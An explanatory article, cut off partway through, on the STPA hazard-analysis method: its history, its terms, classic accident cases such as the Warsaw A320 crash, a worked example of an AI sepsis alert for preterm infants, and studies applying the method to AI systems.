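# Strengths and limits of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for AI safety

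## What is STPA, and why was it developed?

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method for working out how a system could cause harm before it does. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed it for systems in which software, people and organisations share control. Engineers in aviation, defence and car-making now use it widely, and since the early 2020s some researchers have proposed using it for artificial intelligence.

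STPA is one of several hazard analysis techniques. *An STPA Primer* (2013), an early tutorial on the method, describes hazard analysis as "investigating an accident before it happens". The analyst works out which circumstances could lead a planned or existing system to cause harm, so that somebody can change the design or the operating rules in time. Where the analyst looks depends on how they think accidents come about. Someone who thinks accidents begin with broken parts, for example, will go through the parts list. STPA is based on the assumption that accidents happen when nothing keeps the system's behaviour within safe limits, whether or not a part has broken.

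### The vocabulary, in a heated house

A thermostat example can introduce the terms. Suppose an elderly person lives alone in a house where a thermostat on the hallway wall switches the boiler on and off. The definitions below largely follow the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the usual guide to the method.

| Term | Meaning | In the heated house |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | An outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable | The resident dies of cold |
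| Hazard | A system state that leads to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions | The rooms stay below 10°C while the resident is at home |
| System constraint | A condition the system must satisfy to stay out of a hazard | The rooms must stay at 10°C or above while the resident is at home |
| Controller | A person, team, organisation or program that issues control actions | The thermostat, and also the resident who sets it |
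| Control action | A command or restriction that a controller applies to a process or to another controller | "Boiler on", "boiler off" |
| Feedback | Information that returns to the controller about the process | The reading from the temperature sensor |
| Process model | What a controller believes about the state of the process | The thermostat's stored value for the room temperature |

STPA distinguishes hazards from losses so that analysts focus on conditions engineers can influence. Whether a cold house kills anyone depends partly on the weather and the resident's health, which a heating engineer can't control, but the engineer has some control over how cold the rooms get. Leveson and Thomas make the same point with a nuclear power plant: the wind and the location of the nearest city affect how many people die, but engineers can prevent the release of radioactive material. They also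 warn against listing "brake failure" or "hydraulic leak" as a hazard, because these are possible causes, and an analyst who names causes this early tends to overlook others.

The process model is the least familiar of these terms, and much of the method depends on it. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004), which laid the groundwork for STPA, takes four conditions for control from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby. A controller must have a goal, a way to affect the system, a way to find out the system's state, and a model of the system. The model may have only one or two variables for a simple thermostat, but it needs a great many for air traffic control.

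Now suppose the builder put the thermostat directly above a radiator. The sensor correctly registers 21°C at that spot, the program compares this with the setting and keeps the boiler off, and the bedroom drops to 8°C. Every component meets its specification, but the process model no longer matches the house. An STPA analyst would record "boiler stays off while the rooms are below 10°C" as an unsafe control action. The explanation of how the badly placed sensor leads to that action would be recorded as a loss scenario.

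Real accidents have happened this way. Leveson recounts that operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant sent a command to a valve, and the display showed that it had moved when it had not. The designers had wired the indicator to show only that power had reached the valve.

A controller can also control another controller. The resident controls the thermostat, so needs a model of both the house and the thermostat. Someone who turns the dial to 30 to warm the room faster usually has the wrong model of the thermostat. Above the resident there may be a landlord with a duty to inspect the heating, then a housing authority that sets the rules for landlords, then a legislature. Commands and restrictions go down at each level, and reports, complaints and inspection results come back up. A control structure is a diagram of all these controllers, with their control actions and feedback, ordered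 by authority. Leveson's generic version runs from the physical process up through project management and company management to regulators and the US Congress. It treats a regulator as a controller with its own control actions and a process model that may be outdated, so the analyst can ask the same questions about the regulator as about the thermostat.

### From failed parts to missing control

The methods that Leveson wanted to improve on came from mid-century weapons and space programmes. The US military developed failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) in the 1940s, and IEEE's *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)* dates the first formal procedure to 1949. FMEA works upward from the ways each component can fail. In 1966 NASA's *Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* set out an extended version for the Apollo programme, to identify the hardware that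 contributed most to unreliability and crew danger. Fault tree analysis works downward from one unwanted event to the combinations of smaller events that could cause it. According to Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, Bell Telephone Laboratories conceived the technique in 1962. It was first used successfully on the Minuteman nuclear missile, and Boeing then adapted it to aircraft.

These methods suited the machines of their day. *An STPA Primer* explains that the systems consisted of electromechanical parts that engineers could study one at a time, and that testing caught most design errors, leaving mainly random hardware failures. Reliability and safety were nearly the same thing at the time.

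A program does not wear out, and it can destroy the machine it controls while doing exactly what its programmers intended. Leveson often uses the Mars Polar Lander as an example. When the spacecraft unfolded its landing legs, the sensors on them produced a spurious signal. Engineers expected this, but nobody had included it in the software requirements. The software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the descent engines about 40 metres above the surface. A fault tree for such a mission might well contain a box labelled "Software Fails". Leveson calls such boxes useless and misleading, since the software did not fail in any ordinary sense.

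Leveson's second complaint was that the explanation an accident report gives as "the cause" may depend more on who chooses it than on the accident. In 1995, an American Airlines flight approaching Cali, Colombia, turned towards mountains and crashed after a pilot typed "R" into the navigation computer, which needed the full name "ROZO" for the beacon he wanted. No one disputes those events, but Leveson lists seven explanations of the link between them, each of which fully explains the sequence. They include a cross-check the crew skipped, a chart that used a different identifier from the computer's, poor training at the airline, and the lack of any international standard for navigation databases.

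Her alternative was STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), published in 2004, which treats safety as a control problem. In this model, accidents happen when the controls on a system, at any level from a valve to a government, fail to enforce the constraints that keep it out of hazardous states. A broken part is one of several ways this can happen, so STAMP extends the older view. It also treats safety as an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to the whole system and can't be determined from the parts alone. For example, an engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a test bench but has to consider the plant around it to judge whether it is safe.

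STAMP is a set of assumptions about accidents and doesn't explain how to do an analysis. Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) provided two procedures for that. CAST is for investigating accidents that have already happened. STPA has four steps, which are to define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, look for unsafe control actions, and explain how each could arise. The 2018 handbook turned STPA into a tutorial. Its acknowledgements list reviewers from Ford, General Motors, Boeing, Embraer, the US Air Force and the internet company Akamai, which gives some idea of who was interested by then.

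It is hard to tell how far the method has spread since. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, reports wide use in aviation, defence and the car industry, and less in chemical processing, where the older HAZOP technique dominates. The standards body SAE International has published a standard for the method, J3307. An outside view comes from a safety panel of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport. In ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024), the panel notes that a growing number of established aerospace firms have adopted STAMP but generally say nothing about it in public. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check how well the method has worked for these firms.

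### How the method reached AI

The case for applying STPA to AI starts from Dobbe's (2022) argument in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* that AI safety researchers have concentrated on the model, including its objective function, training data and error rates. Dobbe argues that no choice of model or algorithm can make an AI system safe by itself, because harm arises in the larger sociotechnical system, which includes the people, institutions and software around it.

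Predictive policing is Dobbe's clearest example. Developers can adjust a crime-prediction model until its outputs satisfy some measure of fairness. Police officers then use those outputs at their own discretion and make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily. The arrest records become training data for the next model. The controller's actions have therefore biased its feedback, and changes to the model alone cannot fix this.

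The fatal 2016 Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, is a similar example, and it is better documented because federal investigators examined it. The car was driving on Autopilot when a lorry crossed the road in front of it, and neither the driver nor the car braked. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Tesla had not designed the system to recognise a crossing lorry, and that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long stretches. Both problems were in the design, so a search for a broken part would have missed them.

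Dobbe also applies the four conditions for control to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities using a risk-classification system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell into heavy debt and some lost their homes. On Dobbe's reading, the process model left out what a false accusation does to a family, so nobody wrote a constraint to prevent one. Dobbe adds that analysts would "naturally" have identified such hazards if the model had included human consequences. That may be right, but it is a judgement made in hindsight, and the chapter contains no actual STPA of the benefits system. Analysts would still have had to think of including the families in the model. Dobbe also acknowledges that AI systems are so flexible that good process models and control structures are hard to write, and that modelling can entrench existing power relationships.

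In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf, then at the security firm Trail of Bits, reached a similar diagnosis from the perspective of software assurance. Khlaaf criticized AI researchers for borrowing FMEA and fault trees without noticing that those methods rely on the assumption that failures are random and occur at measurable rates. Software fails systematically, because of its design. Machine learning adds a further problem, because developers design how a model learns but not what it will learn. Khlaaf also separates safety from alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human goals and values. A system can do exactly what its makers intended and still harm people, so safety can't be judged by whether the system meets their intent.

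Khlaaf mentions STPA in one sentence, as one of several techniques, including safety cases, that are "additionally necessary" for analysing emergent behaviour. People sometimes cite Khlaaf as an advocate of STPA, which overstates this a little. Khlaaf's main proposal builds on a US military safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, and on the "operational design domain" used for self-driving cars, which states the conditions in which a system is meant to work. Khlaaf's reason is that nobody can assess the risks of a general-purpose model across every conceivable use, so assessors have to define the use first. STPA analysts have to do the same in the first step, when they choose where the system ends.

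Dobbe made the argument again three years later in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), which replies to the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed expert review of AI risks. These arguments for looking at the whole system seem hard to dispute, but whether STPA is a good way to do that is an empirical question.

Leveson and Thomas, who helped develop STPA, write that in every comparison with older methods it found all the accident scenarios the others found and many more, at much lower cost. They cite presentations at MIT's own workshops. In 2026, Leveson was more guarded about the comparisons with HAZOP. She said that very few have been scientific, that inexperienced teams often perform STPA badly, and that researchers still need to study how trained analysts perform and what the work costs. ICAO's panel accepts that STPA probably gives richer results for the effort,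 but lists several drawbacks: analysts need training and practice, the investment grows with the system and may be too much for a very small organisation, and the method doesn't estimate how likely any accident is.

Critics object most to the time and expertise STPA takes and to its dependence on the analyst. Leveson objected to event chains partly because the choice of causes depended on who was choosing, but her own handbook describes a system as "an abstraction conceived by the analyst". The analyst decides which controllers go into the diagram, and the analysis doesn't examine any that are left out. STPA is meant to give wider coverage, but critics question whether the extra findings justify the effort, and whether a second analyst who drew a different diagram of the same AI system would find the same things.

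## How does an STPA of an AI system work, step by step?

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies the four steps of STPA to three AI systems, the simplest of which makes a good worked example.

Developers in the Netherlands were designing a model to predict late-onset sepsis in preterm infants. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the late-onset kind begins days after birth. The model uses linear regression, adding up weighted measurements to produce a score. It is meant to alert staff before they suspect anything, so that they can test and treat the infant sooner, but a clinician makes the final decision.

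The four losses below come from Rismani and colleagues. The hazards, control structure, unsafe control actions and loss scenarios are illustrative, except for a few details credited to Rismani and colleagues.

### Step 1: losses, hazards and the boundary

- L-1: Loss of life or injury to the preterm infants
- L-2: Loss of time
- L-3: Loss of reputation or credibility for the physician in charge
- L-4: Loss of patient privacy

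Only L-1 concerns safety in the ordinary sense. Leveson and Thomas allow any loss that a stakeholder finds unacceptable. They suggest asking users, producers, customers and operators what they value and turning each answer into a loss, so the losses depend on who answers. This list, for instance, includes the physician's reputation but not the distress of parents whose healthy baby is treated for sepsis.

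The analyst also has to decide where the system ends. Leveson and Thomas recommend including the parts the designers have some control over. Rismani and colleagues drew three separate boundaries for the sepsis model, one around data collection and processing, one around model development, and one around physicians' use of the model. The example here covers only the model's use on the ward.

Within that boundary, an analyst might write three hazards, with the losses each can lead to in brackets. Clinicians would have to supply the number marked X.

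- H-1: An infant with sepsis goes without effective treatment for more than X hours [L-1, L-3]
- H-2: An infant loses blood or receives antibiotics without clinical need [L-1, L-2]
- H-3: Unauthorised people can read an infant's health data [L-4]

A hazard has to be a state that nobody ever wants. "An infant has a blood test" is not a hazard, because the ward could not work without blood tests, even though they can end badly. Leveson and Thomas also recommend limiting the list to about seven to ten hazards, avoiding the word "unsafe", which explains nothing, and not mentioning individual components.

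Analysts of AI systems often break the rule against naming components in hazards. Rismani and colleagues, for example, list "Clinician misdiagnoses the patient" as a hazard for the sepsis alert, but this names a component and is closer to a cause. An analyst who starts from that wording will study the clinician's judgement and may never consider an infant whom no clinician examined.

The analyst writes a system constraint by restating a hazard as a requirement that prevents it. H-1 becomes "an infant with sepsis must receive effective treatment within X hours". A constraint can also state what must happen once the hazard has occurred, such as "if an infant with sepsis has gone untreated for X hours, the staff must detect this and begin treatment". *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses both forms in its analysis of a company that builds frontier AI, meaning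 the most capable general-purpose models. The hazard is that safeguards don't match what a deployed model can do. One constraint requires them to match at all times, and another requires the company's system to detect a mismatch and then upgrade the safeguards or restrict the model.

### Step 2: the control structure

This is a small control structure for the ward, with the controllers in descending order of authority.

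| Controller | Control action | What it controls | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital management | Sets the protocol for responding to alerts | Clinician | Incident reports |
| Development team | Sets the alert threshold, updates the model | Early-warning system | Logs of alerts and outcomes |
| Clinician | Orders blood tests, starts and stops antibiotics | Infant | Vital signs, test results, alerts from the early-warning system |

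The alerts are in the feedback column because the clinician may receive an alert and still decide against a test. The table leaves out most of the detail. "Clinician" covers several doctors and nurses, and it doesn't matter yet whether an alert arrives on a screen or a pager. Leveson and Thomas advise starting at this level and adding detail later. They also stress that including an instruction in the diagram doesn't mean people will obey it. Management can set a protocol that nobody follows, and the analyst considers that possibility in later steps.

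They give a procedure for working out what feedback a controller needs. The analyst writes down what the controller is responsible for, then what it has to know to do that, and then where that knowledge could come from. Suppose the clinician is responsible for falling back on ordinary checks whenever the early-warning system stops working. The clinician then has to know whether the system is working, and nothing in the table provides that information. The analyst has found this gap before looking for any unsafe control actions. Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the diagram is sometimes enough to expose flaws that nobody had noticed.

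### Step 3: unsafe control actions

The analyst now takes each control action and asks four questions about it. Could it lead to a hazard if the controller doesn't give it? Could it lead to one if the controller does give it? What if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order? What if it stops too soon or goes on too long? Each answer becomes an unsafe control action (UCA). For the clinician's order of a blood test, the complete row might look like this:

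| Control action | Not giving it | Giving it | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician orders a blood test for sepsis | UCA-1: Clinician does not order the test when the infant is developing sepsis [H-1] | UCA-2: Clinician orders the test when the infant shows no sign of infection and is anaemic from earlier samples [H-2] | UCA-3: Clinician orders the test more than X hours after sepsis begins [H-1]. UCA-4: Clinician orders the test after the first dose of antibiotics [H-1] | Not applicable, because an order has no duration |

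UCA-4 is included because antibiotics can kill the bacteria in the sample. An infected infant then appears uninfected, and the staff may stop treatment.

The empty cell is normal. *Hazard Analysis of Health Information Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* (Kim, 2025) leaves the same cell empty for a hospital IT team that creates an alert, because creating an alert is a single act with no duration. A course of antibiotics has a duration, so its row would need an entry there. An insulin dose has a size, so the analyst would also ask what happens if it is too large or too small.

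Each entry has five parts. In UCA-1 they are the controller (the clinician), the type (does not order), the control action (the test), the context (when the infant is developing sepsis) and the link to a hazard. Beginners tend to get the context wrong. It has to describe the actual situation, so "when the clinician wrongly thinks the infant is well" would be a mistake, because it gives one possible reason for UCA-1 and hides the others.

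The analyst also keeps UCA-1 on the list if the ward has a safeguard against it, such as an experienced nurse who would probably notice a sick baby. Leveson and Thomas describe STPA as a worst-case method, so the analyst assumes the nurse could be busy elsewhere.

They call the four types of unsafe control action "provably complete". That claim covers the types but not the contexts, which analysts still have to think of. A software engineer working alone could ask all four questions about the blood test and never write UCA-4, because it requires knowing how antibiotics affect a blood sample.

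The analyst can turn unsafe control actions into constraints, as with hazards. UCA-1 becomes "the clinician must order the test when the infant is developing sepsis". Clinicians can't simply follow this rule, since sepsis isn't directly visible. To make it useful, the analyst has to find out what could stop a competent clinician from ordering the test.

### Step 4: loss scenarios and requirements

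Leveson and Thomas ask analysts to explain why a controller would give an unsafe control action. The controller might break down, follow a poor decision rule, receive a bad instruction from another controller, or have a wrong process model. Analysts must also explain why a good control action might have no effect, as when the clinician orders the test but the laboratory loses the sample.

A newer version of this step sorts the scenarios by where in the control loop the trouble lies. Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*, use four classes, which would look like this on the ward:

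- Controller: the clinician has the right information and still doesn't order the test.
- Feedback path: the information that reaches the clinician is wrong, late or missing.
- Control path: the clinician orders the test, but the order never reaches the laboratory.
- Controlled process: the staff take a sample, but an infant this small can spare so little blood that the test misses the bacteria.

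Two scenarios for UCA-1 show how the analyst gets from here to requirements. The first concerns the feedback path.

*Scenario 1.* A nurse moves an infant to another cot, where nobody has linked the monitor to the infant's record. The early-warning system receives no new measurements and sends no alert. The clinician takes the lack of an alert to mean the risk is low and does not order a test, although the infant is developing sepsis.

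- R-1: If the early-warning system has received no measurements for an infant for X minutes, the ward display must show this and must not show a risk score for that infant.
- R-2: The ward protocol must tell staff to return to ordinary checks on the infant until the measurements resume.

*Scenario 2.* The early-warning system sends a correct alert. In the past week the clinician has responded to several alerts for infants who turned out to be well, and the alert gives no reason for the high score. The clinician assumes it is another false alarm and does not order a test.

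- R-3: Each alert must show which measurements raised the score.
- R-4: The development team must review the share of false alerts every month, and must change the model or the threshold when the share exceeds a limit agreed with the clinicians.

Scenario 2 builds on a remark by Rismani and colleagues that a physician who doesn't understand the reason for an alarm could order the wrong test or make the wrong diagnosis. The early-warning system works correctly in this scenario, at least this time.

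R-1 concerns the software and R-2 the staff. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), an STPA of a robot that assists with breast imaging, also produced both design and operating requirements, including timing limits, confirmation steps and changes to the interface. The analysts recommend wording requirements so that they are testable. R-1 is testable because an engineer can disconnect a monitor and watch the display. R-4 is harder to test because the hospital has to wait months to see whether anyone does the review.

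A scenario has to be a connected story. Leveson and Thomas say the most common mistake in this step is to list separate factors, such as "sensor failure" or "delayed feedback", which makes it easy to overlook how they combine. In Scenario 1, an unlinked monitor would do little harm if the display showed the gap, or if the clinician didn't find a blank display reassuring.

One unsafe control action can arise from many scenarios. Kim analyzed a case where a hospital IT team fails to update an alert rule after a drug's identification code changes. A cyberattack might have blocked the notice of the change. The team might also believe that another group has already updated the rule, be waiting for a slow approval process, or have orders to freeze all changes. Or it might notice that the alert never appears and wrongly conclude that the rule is working, the same mistake as in Scenario 1.

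At the end, the analyst can trace R-1 back through Scenario 1, UCA-1 and H-1 to the death of an infant. A developer who later wants to remove the warning from a crowded display can check this record to see what the warning was for.

### When the clinician has to obey the alert

So far the physician has been free to ignore an alert. Rismani and colleagues point out that a hospital could make use of the early-warning system mandatory, and that the system would then constrain the physician's decisions. In their view, this would move the system above the physician in the diagram and change the alert from feedback into a control action.

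The analyst must now ask the four questions about the alert itself. "Early-warning system sends an alert when the infant has no infection" becomes an unsafe control action that leads directly to H-2, because nobody is allowed to stop the test. When alerts were advisory, the same false alarm did harm only if a clinician believed it. Scenario 2 no longer applies, because the clinician can't dismiss an alert. In the scenario that replaces it, the clinician can see that a loose sensor caused the high score but orders the test anyway because the protocol requires it. The matching requirement is that a clinician must be able to cancel an alert and record the reason.

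Developers also have to do more of the work. When they rewrite the new unsafe control actions as constraints, one says that the system must send an alert whenever an infant is developing sepsis, and another that it must never send one when there is no infection. No statistical model can satisfy both every time, and lowering the threshold to catch more cases will produce more false alarms. An analyst can record this conflict, but STPA doesn't help choose the threshold because it doesn't estimate how likely each error is. This limits its usefulness for machine learning, where developers usually have to trade one kind of error against another.

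Leveson and Thomas might draw the mandatory version differently. In their example, a pilot declares an emergency and air traffic control has to respond, but the pilot has no authority over air traffic control, so the declaration counts as feedback. By the same reasoning, hospital management controls the clinician through its rule, and the alert is only information that triggers the rule. They also think that mistakes about who controls whom rarely change the results much, because an analyst who overlooks a missing control action in step 3 will find it as missing feedback in step 4.

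That is probably right for missing and late alerts, but it is less convincing when deciding who should be responsible for a false one. Rismani and colleagues are interested in that question. They report that drawing the diagram made them ask whether clinicians had to use the warning or could choose to, and they see this as a way to establish who is accountable for a harm.

### What the 2024 study did

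Rismani and colleagues chose three systems that differed in model type, setting and the role of the human user. The lead author did each analysis, the co-authors reviewed it, and the team checked the results against published research and with subject-matter experts.

| Case | AI system | Main sources of information | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Linear regression; a clinician decides | A preliminary meeting with the developer and data scientist, and a published paper | Infant's life or health, time, physician's reputation, privacy |
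| Insulin dosing | Reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards; it sets doses in an artificial pancreas with no human in the loop | Monthly meetings with two researchers | Patient's life or health, quality of life, efficiency, money |
| Storyboarding | Text-to-image models that artists use to plan videos | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants | Creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality, reputation |

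The sepsis case had the weakest basis. Rismani and colleagues don't mention consulting any clinician or nurse for it, although use of the alert on the ward was one of the three parts they analysed.

The team drew three boundaries for each system and a control diagram for each boundary, nine diagrams in all. The sepsis and storyboarding cases each had one boundary for data, one for model development and one for use. Instead of a data boundary, the insulin case had one for the period when the algorithm itself controls the dose. In the diagram for the sepsis data, every controller was a person or a group, such as the hospital's database manager, and they controlled the dataset. In one of the insulin diagrams, the controllers included the learning algorithm and the pump.

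The losses fell into three classes. Safety-critical losses are deaths, injuries and damage to property or the environment. Performance-related losses occur when the system does its job badly, loses somebody money or damages their reputation. Sociotechnical losses cover other harms to people and groups, such as a loss of privacy or autonomy. The storyboarding case had no safety-critical losses, so a traditional safety analyst might have found nothing to examine.

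They also found three classes of unsafe control action:

- Functional: the controller malfunctions, as when the insulin pump can't release enough insulin.
- Poor design decisions or misuse: a person makes a bad choice. For example, the data team might train the sepsis model on clinical variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. The model would then look accurate on old records but give no early warning.
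- Communication and coordination: the model developers receive the wrong safety requirements, or have no time to meet them before the launch.

These classes are useful prompts, but they sort unsafe control actions by cause, and the handbook leaves causes to step 4. An analyst who files an unsafe control action under "functional" may not look for an organisational cause.

Rismani and colleagues examined whether features of AI such as opaque models and unpredictable capabilities would require major changes to STPA. They concluded that the method needed only a few adaptations, mostly in step 1. People broadly agree that an aeroplane shouldn't crash, but they don't agree on what counts as harm from an image generator, so the team recommends drawing losses from published lists of algorithmic harms, regulations and the affected communities. The team also had trouble drawing a boundary around the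 model, because developers don't control, and sometimes don't understand, what it learns. Step 4 worked well without changes.

Some of the findings were about organisations. In the storyboarding case, the team noticed that the data scientist had no feedback loop with the analyst responsible for the safety requirements, and suggested that the company might need a formal approval step for training data. Across the cases, the people who built a model often had no contact with the people who had collected its data.

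The team drew on their experience to write PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guideline for people with no training in system safety. They tested an early draft on four graduate students and used the feedback to clarify the wording. This is slim evidence that untrained people can do the analysis well, and Rismani and colleagues say that PHASE requires adequate expertise and time. They also warn that somebody could use a poor analysis to justify an unsafe design. They did not compare their results with real incidents, so the study shows that analysts can apply the steps to AI, but not that the hazards they found were the ones that mattered.

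They did the research between September 2022 and December 2023 and released the paper in October 2024. None of the three cases involved what they call agentic AI. They expect that mapping who does and doesn't have control would also help with such systems, but they did not try it.

### Other AI products and a hospital system in use

Before PHASE, Rismani, Delos Santos and Moon (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied both STPA and FMEA to text-to-image models at three stages, from data processing to use. Crombie and Byrne (2023), in *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance*, applied STPA to a language-processing system at their employer, The Aerospace Corporation. The company's managers write weekly reports about their customers. One model picks out passages with a negative tone, and another looks for similar problems across customers, so that a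 person can review them as possible risks to several customers.

Crombie and Byrne drew 13 control structures and wrote 155 loss scenarios, 69 about unsafe control actions and 86 about control actions that are executed incorrectly or have no effect. They proposed over 100 remedies. One hazard on their list is that managers leave bad news out of their reports. Better models would not fix that, and the proposed remedy was guidance from the chief engineer's office telling managers to report problems. The list also includes "backdoor malware" and flawed model logic, which are causes rather than hazards by the handbook's standard.

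The closest real counterpart to the sepsis example is the analysis by Thomas and colleagues of clinical alerts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for veterans. The alerts use hand-written rules, not machine learning, but clinicians were already using them. The analysts interviewed staff and limited the system boundary to what they could analyze within the research contract. They say their lists are not exhaustive.

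One of their unsafe control actions is nearly the same as UCA-1: a clinician does not order a diagnostic test when the patient has a documented symptom that calls for one. In their scenario, the clinician has seen so many incorrect alerts that they no longer trust the system. Other scenarios would be hard to think of without talking to the staff. For example, alerts about dangerous drug interactions can look the same as trivial ones. A doctor may type a medicine into the notes as free text, unaware that the alert rules can't read it. A broken rule can stay broken because the IT team finds out only if somebody files a report.

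Thomas and colleagues traced much of this to the organisation. Three or four people managed thousands of rules, diagnostic logs were kept for only 30 days, and nobody was responsible for checking whether a rule was still useful. Their first recommendation was to give the rules a formal owner, which somebody studying only the alert software would have had little reason to suggest.

More recent analyses cover newer kinds of AI. Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025) used STPA to study engineers who rely on large language models in safety-critical work. They found risks in how the tool behaves and in how engineers interact with it. They proposed validation practices and training, but say the effect of these still needs testing. Negri (2026), of Amazon Robotics, proposed using STPA to design a safety supervisor that operates while robots are running, in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous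 Mobile Robots*. Negri argues that older machine-safety standards assume engineers can specify all of a machine's behaviour at design time. The framework was still in development when Negri presented it in March 2026.

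## Why can STPA find risks that arise when no part has failed?

In the sepsis example, an infant could go without a blood test although every device worked and the clinician was competent. STPA can find scenarios like this because its underlying theory of accidents treats safety as an emergent property, which depends on how the parts of a system interact. Those interactions stay safe only within certain constraints, which someone or something must enforce using feedback. An accident therefore requires a flaw somewhere in this loop of control and feedback, and a broken part is only one possible flaw.

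### From emergence to control loops

*A Systems Theoretic Approach to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, Daouk and colleagues, 2003) compares safety to the shape of an apple, which depends on the apple's cells but has no meaning in a description of a single cell.

In a more practical example, a rental car company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries and turned off their engines, the device disabled the cars. According to Leveson and Thomas, the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. The device had worked as designed, and an engineer who tested the car and the ferry separately would have found no fault in either.

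Leveson and Thomas accept that studying parts separately sometimes works. The parts must operate independently, behave the same alone as they do together, and have no feedback loops between them. An engineer must also be able to examine their interactions two at a time. These conditions hold for a machine's weight, which is the sum of the weights of its parts, but often not for safety, especially in systems that combine software and people.

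A system needs constraints because its parts have to give up some freedom for the whole to be safe. If every airline flew whenever it liked, too many aircraft would try to land at Heathrow at once, which would be dangerous even if every aircraft were in perfect condition. Air traffic controllers therefore keep aircraft a minimum distance apart. Enforcing a constraint takes a feedback loop because conditions keep changing. The controllers have to keep checking where the aircraft are and correcting them as they move.

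The conclusion that every accident involves a flaw in control is nearly true by definition, because Leveson and Thomas count design features, maintenance procedures, regulation, insurance, the courts, culture and even self-interest as forms of control. It is hard to imagine an accident that would count against the theory, so collecting accidents that fit can't confirm it. It makes more sense to treat the theory as a guide to where to look, and to ask whether analysts who use it find things that matter.

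### How a loop goes wrong while the parts work

The guide directs analysts to several kinds of flaw. The first three examples below come from Leveson and Thomas.

- **A wrong process model.** TCAS, a device that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft, assumes when it starts up that it is on the ground. Pilots can restart it in the air, and it then begins with values that may be wrong.
- **Missing or late feedback.** Pilots at the University of Graz kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, though the same pedals survived in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it stops. The simulator didn't show this, so the pilots braked harder and for longer than they needed to. Stronger pedals would have hidden the problem, and better software would solve it.
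- **Conflicting controllers.** US aviation rules divide some decisions equally between the pilot and the airline's operations centre. Confusion about who was deciding has led to accidents.
- **A sound rule in a context nobody foresaw.** The software on an Airbus A320 held back the brakes until it had evidence that the aircraft was on the ground. This is sensible, because reverse thrust in mid-air is dangerous.

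In September 1993 that rule contributed to a fatal crash in Warsaw. Thomas (2018) explains that the software checked for 6.3 tons of weight on each main landing gear leg and for wheels turning at 72 knots or more. The aircraft landed in a crosswind, so one side touched down first, and its wheels slid on the wet runway instead of turning. The wheel brakes came on four seconds late and the reverse thrust nine seconds late. Two people died. The software had worked as its designers intended. Airbus later lowered the weight threshold to two tons.

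These kinds of flaw overlap. At Warsaw, the software applied the rule in an unforeseen context, and its process model was also wrong, since it treated an aircraft on the runway as still flying.

### The aircraft wheel brakes

The main worked example in Leveson and Thomas's handbook is an airliner's wheel braking system. Before landing, pilots can arm Autobrake, which applies the brakes automatically after touchdown. One hazard is that the aircraft doesn't slow down enough. An unsafe control action that leads to this hazard is Autobrake giving no brake command as the aircraft rolls down the runway, even though the pilots armed it.

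Leveson and Thomas work backwards from the missing brake command. Autobrake might give no command if its process model showed that the aircraft had already stopped. They then look for feedback that could cause this error while the aircraft is still moving, and identify the wheel speed signal. When a wheel skids, another function, anti-skid, eases the brakes in pulses, and the wheel speed signal can briefly drop to zero. Autobrake's process model then shows that the aircraft has stopped, so Autobrake doesn't brake.

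The sensor may be accurate, because a locked wheel isn't turning. Anti-skid is working as intended, and Autobrake is following its rule. An engineer would find the problem only by considering the two functions together.

In a separate scenario, anti-skid might treat slow taxiing as a skid and release the brakes when the pilot needs them. It detects a skid by slow wheel rotation or a sudden change in speed, and the wheels also turn slowly when an aircraft taxis slowly. Leveson and Thomas therefore add the constraint that anti-skid must not release the brakes during low-speed taxiing.

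A slow or stationary wheel can mean that the aircraft has stopped, is skidding, or is taxiing. A more reliable wheel sensor would not help, because the wheel's speed doesn't distinguish between these situations. The designer needs other information, such as a separate measurement of the aircraft's speed over the ground.

### Managers and regulators as controllers

STAMP uses the same loop to describe people in offices. In the 2026 paper, Leveson matches the loop's parts to three management terms. A controller's responsibility is what it has to keep safe, its authority is the set of control actions it can use, and its accountability depends partly on feedback. For example, a regulator responsible for clean water needs the authority to set conditions for utilities and reliable feedback on whether they meet them. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the same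 theory of control to frontier AI.

The water disaster in Walkerton, a town of 4,800 people in Ontario, Canada, shows how far up such an analysis can go. In May 2000, heavy rain washed bacteria from farm manure into a shallow well. Seven people died and more than 2,300 fell ill. The official *Report of the Walkerton Inquiry* (O'Connor, 2002) found that the farmer had followed proper practices.

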